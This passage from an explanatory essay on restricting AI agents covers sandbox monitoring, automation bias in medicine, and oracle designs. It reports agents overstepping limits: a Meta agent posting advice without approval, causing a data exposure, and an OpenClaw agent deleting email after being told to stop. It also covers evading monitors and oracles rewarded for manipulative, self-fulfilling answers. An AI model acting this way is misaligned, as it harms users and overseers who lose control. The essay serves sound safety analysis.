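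In its October post, OpenAI says that these agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while also hiding from its monitors. This leaves open the possibility that they found other routes, so the barrier depends partly on software or people noticing an attempt in time. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around its security, but accepts that more powerful models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about. No outside evaluator has confirmed that the monitoring catches every attempt, and the company's record in 2026 is a reason for some caution. Still, an agent that has to defeat several barriers while being monitored is much less likely to edit a stranger's wiki than one that only has to find a site with old software.

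OpenAI has continued to look for flaws since October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had used GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, to test its training infrastructure, and had tightened network restrictions in response to what such tests found. A separate test measured whether the model would exploit a service outside its assignment. It refrained in 99.93% of attempts without safety instructions and in every attempt with them. That is a very good result, but a 0.07% violation rate would still mean about nine violations in 13,000 attempts, the number of edits the agents made to DseWiki in one week.

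The UK's AI Security Institute also ran every evaluation "with the internet off" when it tested two of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A live connection would have added little to that test, since everything the models had to attack was inside the simulation.

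## Meta, March 2026, and experiments with doctors: harm through advice that people follow

An agent that can't change a system itself can still do damage if somebody follows its advice. In March 2026 an employee at Meta acted on wrong technical advice from one of the company's agents. For about two hours afterwards, other employees could see company and user data they had no permission to see.

The Information first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee read it there and followed the advice.

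Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) says the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted more than two. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, Meta said nobody had misused user data and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Neither The Verge nor ITPro describes the advice itself, so it is hard to judge how obvious the mistake should have been.

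### The post and the exposure

The agent needed write access to post its answer. With read-only access it could have answered only the engineer, who might have spotted the mistake or tested the advice before passing it on. The Verge notes that it isn't clear whether the engineer meant to post the answer.

By Meta's account, the agent made no technical change itself. The exposure happened because an employee who had permission to make the change followed the agent's advice without knowing it was wrong. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, except that the employee, unlike the compiler in Hardy's example, could have questioned the advice.

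So a read-only agent would have given Meta one more chance to catch the error, but the exposure could still have happened if the engineer had found the answer plausible and pasted it into the forum. A second reader may also add less protection than one would hope, because someone reading a colleague's post may assume the colleague has already checked it.

Another accident at Meta a month earlier would have been much easier to prevent. Futurism reports that Summer Yue, the company's director of AI safety, let an OpenClaw agent control her computer, and it nearly emptied her email inbox even though she told it to stop. Because the agent was deleting the messages itself, limiting it to read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions.

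### Meta's defence

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, which a human could have done too. A disclaimer in the footer labeled the answer as coming from a bot, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. Clayton said there would have been no incident if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

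Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, sees the same facts as the reason to worry. He told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach: "It just needed a human to trust its output." Kairinos has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this, but I don't think Meta's statement answers him. A check would have prevented the exposure, but that is true of any error that does harm only when a reader acts on it, and Meta can't infer from it how often its engineers will check.

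The disclaimer is probably weak protection too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians' diagnoses worse whichever label it carried.

Clayton's remark that a human could have given the same advice also points to a problem with permissions, though he may not have intended that. If one employee can expose sensitive data by following a bad forum post, the permission to make that change is too broad, whoever wrote the post. Meta could require a second person to confirm such changes, which would limit the harm from any bad advice.

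### Radiologists and a supposed AI

The most careful measurements of whether readers catch wrong advice come from medicine, where researchers know the right answer and can plant a wrong one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads to two kinds of error. People commit errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, as Meta's employee did, and errors of omission when they overlook something because the machine didn't flag it.

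The standard example of the first kind is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the usual scale for reporting them. Next to each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made this category correct for all of the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

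| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they still got most of the images wrong.

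The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with no suggestions, so part of each gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high error rate. How the error rate affected the result is unclear. Frequent errors give readers more reason to become suspicious, so they might be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion from a tool that errs only once in 200 images.

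A later pilot study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues did include unaided readings, and it used a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers read a set of mammograms without help and again with the tool six weeks later. In 14 of the 60 cases analyzed, the tool had failed to mark a cancer. The readers' median sensitivity in those cases, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at these images slightly less.

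False alarms did no comparable harm. When the tool marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% on their own. With only ten readers these figures are rough, but they suggest that people dismiss a needless warning more easily than they notice a missing one. In the refund shop, a clerk could fairly easily reject a draft that wrongly accused a customer of fraud, but would find it harder to catch one that failed to mention that the customer had already received the refund, because nothing on the screen would look wrong.

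### Doctors and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for any of them. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

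Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points.

The 76.1% understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it averages three cases with flawed advice and three with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with sound advice, it was right in only about 62% of those with flawed advice. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether a flawed recommendation is worse than none.

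Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did measure how doctors performed without advice. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, 16 multiple-choice questions each. A physician first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the medical sources it cited, and could revise. The system ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model well behind the current best. The researchers used the system's own mistakes rather than planting errors.

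Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse with the system than without it. But the average combines two opposite effects, which one can separate by working through the counts that Chanda and colleagues published:

| | Decisions | Correct before seeing the advice | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's answer was right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| System's answer was wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
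| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

On the questions that the system got wrong, the physicians would have done better without it. They had been right on their own in 48 of these 92 decisions. After seeing the system's wrong answer, they kept the right one in 31 of the 48 (64.6%) and gave it up in 17. Chanda and colleagues describe this as discriminating reliance rather than blind deference, which seems fair, although the physicians still lost about a third of their right answers.

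The system was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so on these questions the gains far outweighed the losses, and its errors are not a reason for doctors to work without AI. A stronger system would make errors less often, which means a lower p in the cost model, but it would not necessarily raise d, the share of errors that the reader catches. It may well lower d, since people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right, and its remaining mistakes may be the plausible ones.

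Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The physicians in Pakistan had just spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI output. The trial didn't include untrained physicians, so they might have done even worse without the course, but they still made many errors after it. Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, similarly finds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

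People don't necessarily notice when the advice they are given is wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians diagnosed autism with 62.5% accuracy when a support system was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence didn't vary with whether the system was right. It tended to be higher when the system was on, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

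### Explanations

One possible remedy is to have the AI explain its reasoning so that readers can see where it goes wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

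The step-by-step version raised doctors' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when it came with little or none. So the reasoning barely changed how often they caught an error. It seems to have helped in other ways. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often, and GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it didn't. The researchers still found an advantage after adjusting for GPT-4's higher accuracy.

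The ranked list did much worse, with radiologists adopting its first item between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time when that item was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list look complete, so readers stop considering anything else. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a couple of cases with unusually convincing wrong answers could have shifted these percentages a lot.

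Citations had a larger and more worrying effect in the dermatology study. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported the system's answer. When the system was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign citations at random, so the most plausible wrong answers may also have had the most convincing sources. Still, in most of the cases where the doctors saw support, they gave up a correct answer even though they had the evidence in front of them and instructions to judge it separately from the answer.

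Explanations probably help when they make checking quicker than doing the task from scratch. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that supports this, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as verification gets harder. A clerk can check a refund draft in a few seconds if it shows the delivery date next to the relevant line of the policy, but not if it gives three persuasive paragraphs on why the customer deserves the money.

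### Stated confidence and deciding first

Another remedy is to tell the reader how far to trust each piece of advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models made by different developers.

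This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the best evidence here that a simple change to the screen can help, although the true effect could be quite small. I also expect the effect to be smaller outside the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on similar material may make it too, and the traffic light would then show green next to a wrong answer.

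Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But every physician in the dermatology study had committed to an answer first, and they still abandoned right answers in 17 of 48 cases. Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues mention earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis considerably if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and hardly at all if they came later. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

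If a clerk at the refund shop works out each case before opening the assistant's draft, the assistant saves no time, because the clerk has already done the whole job. The shop could reserve this approach for large refunds, where a second opinion is worth the clerk's time.

A second AI system that checks the first might accept a false claim because of who supposedly made it. In a small pilot, Roy and colleagues had agents answer 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. When the finding came from an image-analysis tool, Claude Opus 5 gave up its correct answer in 1 of 13 cases. When a sentence attributed the finding to a radiologist, it did so in 10 of 13. The two versions differed in more than the supposed source, and 13 cases are very few. But a shop that used an AI checker should at least test how it handles a draft saying that a manager has already approved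 the refund.

### A measured catch rate in the refund shop

The earlier refund example used invented catch rates for careful and hurried clerks. If clerks instead caught 64.6% of all wrong drafts, the rate at which the dermatologists kept a correct answer, then over 10,000 requests the shop would expect to lose $3,540 to ordinary errors and $35,400 to the rare disastrous one, and pay $5,000 for review. The total of about $44,000 is well below the $110,000 it would lose if the assistant paid refunds without review, but more than twice the $18,000 for careful clerks.

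Even 64.6% overstates how often doctors catch wrong advice, because it counts only doctors who had already found the right answer by themselves. Across all 92 decisions with wrong advice, the doctors ended up right 34% of the time. With a 34% catch rate, the shop's expected loss is about $78,000, close to the figure for hurried clerks.

The difference matters most if the shop has another protection against the disastrous error, such as a ceiling on refunds. The clerks must then cover their $5,000 cost by catching ordinary errors alone. Those errors cost $10,000 in all, so the clerks must catch at least half of them, which they do at the first rate but not at the second. Review of routine refunds is therefore worth paying for if the clerks know the policy well enough to decide alone, and perhaps not if they rely on the draft for the answer.

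Most refunds are easier to check than dermatology questions, which should help the clerks. But the dermatologists knew they were in a study and saw a wrong answer in about one of every eight questions, while a clerk sees one in about 50 drafts during ordinary work. For both reasons, I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

The shop can do better by measuring its own rate the way the researchers did: mixing drafts with known errors into the clerks' work, blocking any payments that result, and counting how many of the errors the clerks catch. This also works for the disastrous error, which would almost never come up by chance in a short trial. Planting ten $100,000 refunds wouldn't show how often the assistant makes that mistake, but it would give the shop a first idea of whether anyone would notice.

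### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

Meta's argument that its agent only gave an answer has a close parallel in European law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. When a person who had been refused a loan asked about the score behind the refusal, SCHUFA outlined how it calculated scores but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It added that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions.

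The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

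The Court worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The rule would not apply to the agency that calculated the score, and the bank could hardly explain a score without knowing how it was calculated. Under the ruling, such scoring is lawful only if one of the regulation's exceptions applies: it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

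The ruling would not have covered the incident at Meta, where the advice was about a technical system, not a person. It normally wouldn't cover a $40 refund either, because the refund isn't significant enough. But a lender whose staff approve nearly every recommendation from an AI assistant should take the ruling seriously, even if the assistant can't approve a loan itself.

"Draws strongly" is a sensible test but hard to apply, because the Court gave no percentage and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. If an assistant is right 98% of the time, staff who check every case carefully will still agree with it about 98% of the time. To tell them apart from staff who approve everything unread, one has to look at the catch rate in the cases where the assistant was wrong.

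### The FDA's rule for clinical software

American law uses a different test for software that advises doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software doesn't count as a medical device, and is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules, if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

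A tool that reads mammograms therefore fails the first condition, however well it explains its suggestions. An assistant that answers written questions and cites its sources has a better chance of qualifying for the exemption. In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the FDA expects developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they built it on and how they validated it. Software for urgent decisions generally falls outside the exemption, since a doctor in an emergency has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

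The last condition is that a doctor can review the basis for the software's recommendation, and the dermatology study gives reason to doubt that this is enough. The physicians in that study could read the cited sources and had to assess each one. In 15 of 23 cases, they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one that the sources seemed to support. The chance to check is useful, because a doctor without it could do little but trust or ignore the software, but it is a poor guide to how many errors doctors will catch.

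In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and it treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. The 2026 revision is more lenient. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other conditions.

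The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives the change some support, because their radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when GPT-4 gave it as a list of diagnoses ranked by likelihood. I would still want to see that result repeated with a newer model and more cases of wrong advice before basing a rule on it. The radiologists might also have thought for themselves more if the list had been unranked.

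## Proposals for an AI that only answers questions

Before companies had coding agents to restrict, researchers proposed an extreme form of read-only access for AI systems far more capable than people. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. An oracle might design a drug or forecast a drought, and people would decide what to do with the answer. If its goals were flawed, it would have no money, machines or network connection to pursue them with. The paper still found that an oracle would be very difficult to control.

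In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building "tool AI" instead of agents. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's more general description. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best serve some aim, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to its user. The refund shop's two assistants differ in the same way. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deliberately trick its user, since it has no aim of its own that this would serve.

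Branwen also cites Bostrom's observation that people can check some answers easily. Working out an exam timetable for a large university is hard, but a short program can confirm that no student has two exams at once, so it hardly matters why the oracle chose that timetable. Forecasts and advice are more difficult because often nobody can check them until later, when people may already have acted on them.

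### Answers that make themselves true

Whether an oracle has an incentive to manipulate people depends on how its developers reward it. If the reward depends on what happens after people read an answer, the oracle may be able to increase its reward by giving answers that influence those people.

Suppose a regulator asks an oracle how likely a certain bank is to fail this month, publishes the answer and scores it afterwards (all figures here are invented). The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. If the forecast is 2%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If the forecast is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so this bank's chance of failing rises to 99%.

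Both forecasts are accurate, but the oracle scores better by ruining the bank, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict than a less certain one. The expected penalty for an accurate forecast p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.0196 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the one that causes the run. This doesn't require malice, because if the oracle ever gave the second answer in training, the lower penalty would make it more likely to give such answers again.

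*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing may well pick a wording that makes its answer come true. But people who ask about future risks want a warning that leads someone to prevent the harm. An oracle rewarded for being right gets no reward for a flood warning that leads people to close the barrier, because the flood then never comes.

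Karnofsky's tool can have the same problem, depending on how its developers judge the explanations it displays. Suppose the refund shop trains its drafting assistant by rewarding it whenever a clerk accepts a draft. The assistant then has an incentive to write drafts that clerks will accept, which may not be correct. This incentive arises when developers train a system on results that its own answers have influenced. A system trained only to predict records of past events doesn't have it, because its answers can't change the past.

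### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will give that answer. The operators could switch it off before anyone reads what it wrote, but then it would have no incentive to answer well either. The counterfactual oracle is their way around this:

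1. Someone asks about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle writes its answer, o. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

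The reward rule is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving its honest expectation of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule. Since the oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, its best answer is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads it. Persuading the reader earns nothing.

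In the bank example, the rule reverses the oracle's preference:

| Forecast of failure | Expected penalty if depositors read it | Expected penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.9605 |

Only the last column affects a counterfactual oracle's reward. When nobody reads the forecast, no run happens, so predicting 99% is a serious mistake.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a well-trained counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. Investors read this, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on the profit after publication would do better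 to forecast 10.5, because the company would then earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, exactly as forecast.

During training, the network's error fell to zero in the hidden cases but not in the public ones. The answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, so its usefulness depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know if a bank is sound and a town that wants to know whether it will flood if nobody acts should both prefer this kind of answer. However, it gives the wrong number to an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn.

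The design also can't handle questions that nobody can score automatically. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the answer is informative only if somebody gives the treatment in the hidden cases and measures the result. A question about the year 2060 would produce no reward until then. Learning is slow too, because a system that hides one answer in 100 needs 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers.

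When an answer is erased, the person who asked can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. The forecast would then again depend on an oracle's influence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so people can read every answer. The drawback is presumably that the quality of the answers depends on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

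The refund shop could use this idea even if it isn't concerned about superintelligence. On a random 1% of requests, it could hide the assistant's draft, let an experienced clerk decide alone, and train the assistant only on those cases. Training would then not reward the assistant for persuasive wording. The shop would have to pay for about 100 unaided decisions in every 10,000 requests, and the assistant would still learn any mistakes the clerk makes.

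### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The list doesn't include any answer that would persuade people to release the oracle.

One of their examples asks which company's shares will perform best over the next week. The list L contains the companies, and the reward is

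R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's place in the final ranking. With 26 companies, choosing the best earns 1, choosing the third-best earns 23/25, or 0.92, and choosing the worst earns nothing.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers prevents elaborate manipulation but not self-fulfilling answers, because people read the oracle's choice before the outcome that determines its reward. If a regulator asks which of 20 banks will fail next and publishes the reply, the oracle can start a run on any of them by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer stays the best after people have heard it. They write that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

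Combining several short answers can also be dangerous. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, enough to choose among 32 options, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message and both gain from its effect. For the same reason, an oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, not on what a long series of answers achieves.

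The design can handle some questions whose answers are hard to judge. To have the oracle choose a research project from a list, the operators could fund its choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out. This judgement can be entirely subjective. But the operators have to fund a second project each time, and the oracle can't propose an idea that isn't on the list.

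For the refund shop, the list could be "pay", "refuse" and "ask a manager". The answer couldn't contain a web address, so an attack like EchoLeak couldn't use it to leak a customer's details. A planted instruction in a complaint could still turn "refuse" into "pay", though, and the clerk would get no explanation to check. Ordinary software could partly make up for this by showing the relevant facts next to the recommendation.

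### How far text alone can move people

Both designs guard against persuasion by the oracle. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive existing models are. The UK's AI Security Institute supported its four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. In the control condition, participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information. All the groups of human persuaders except the randomly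 recruited one competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

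The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, this number predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that their partner had lied.

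This supports Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea of restricting an oracle's output, since shorter and slower messages persuaded people less. But at about 50 words a message, the AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so limiting the length of its answers protects people much less than restricting it to a short list of answers. A length limit may still be worthwhile for the refund shop, because a draft with three claims takes less time to check than one with twelve.

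In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second donation, about four and a half months after the first. The fading matters for elections, but it matters less when people follow advice at once, as when a clerk approves a refund within a minute, because the persuasion only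 has to last until they act.

The researchers told the models to persuade and gave them a strategy, so the experiments show what an oracle might be able to do if its training rewarded it for changing minds, not whether an AI would manipulate people unprompted. The participants had also volunteered to talk, and only an opinion and a pound were at stake. An engineer has more reason to be suspicious when an AI asks for a production credential, and can consult colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on chatbots that shift political views without instructions to persuade, but that isn't necessarily manipulation, because accurate information changes minds too. Text can also cause harm without persuasion, as it did when an employee at Meta followed an agent's mistaken advice.

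### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called Scientist AI. One part of the system would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty, so a question with several plausible answers should get a probability for each instead of one confident reply.

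Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle maximises reward, and they arrange the reward so that manipulation doesn't increase it. Bengio and colleagues instead want to avoid building a system that pursues goals. One method is to fix a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. In the bank example, the system would learn from records of earlier banks and get no reward for what depositors did after reading its forecast. Another method is to restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody heard the forecast. They present these methods as reducing, but not eliminating, the risk that goal-directed behaviour emerges or that the system influences the world more subtly.

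Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design. The design's intended uses include helping human scientists and helping researchers build even more capable AI, a job that Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. Scientist AI could also check other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was too high. At the refund shop, it might give a 97% chance that a $100,000 refund is a mistake, and the payment system would block the refund. Such a checker doesn't get tired as a clerk does, but the shop would have to measure its catch rate too.

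One objection is that a system without goals can still serve as the main part of an agent. Anything that predicts text well can predict what a capable agent would write next. A user could ask for that agent's next step, carry it out, report the result and ask again, and a short program could automate this. Branwen had thought such worries were mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. So Scientist AI would stay an oracle only if its operators kept its answers away from tools that act on them, the same kind of restriction a read-only assistant needs.

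Honest answers can also be dangerous if people misuse them. Branwen quotes Bostrom as saying that an oracle that works exactly as intended would give its operator immense power. Restricting what the AI can change doesn't restrict what its operator does with a correct answer about, say, how to make a weapon.

### Whether tools can compete with agents

Branwen argues that even a safe tool AI would lose out to agents, partly because the people who use it slow it down. If people account for half the time it takes to make a decision, a faster AI can at most double the pace. Suppose the refund shop's assistant needs 20 seconds to write a draft and the clerk needs 60 to check it. Making the assistant infinitely fast would cut the time per request from 80 seconds to 60, but removing the clerk would cut it to 20. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay and, eventually,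 of the errors. Branwen's example is chess played by teams of people and programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the human on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. It can ask for the most informative data, run an experiment and try again. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to play the board game Go by predicting the moves in human games, then played against itself and went from professional strength to beating everyone. Branwen adds a short proof that agents can't be worse: an agent that takes no action except communicating is a tool, so agents can match any tool and do better whenever acting helps.

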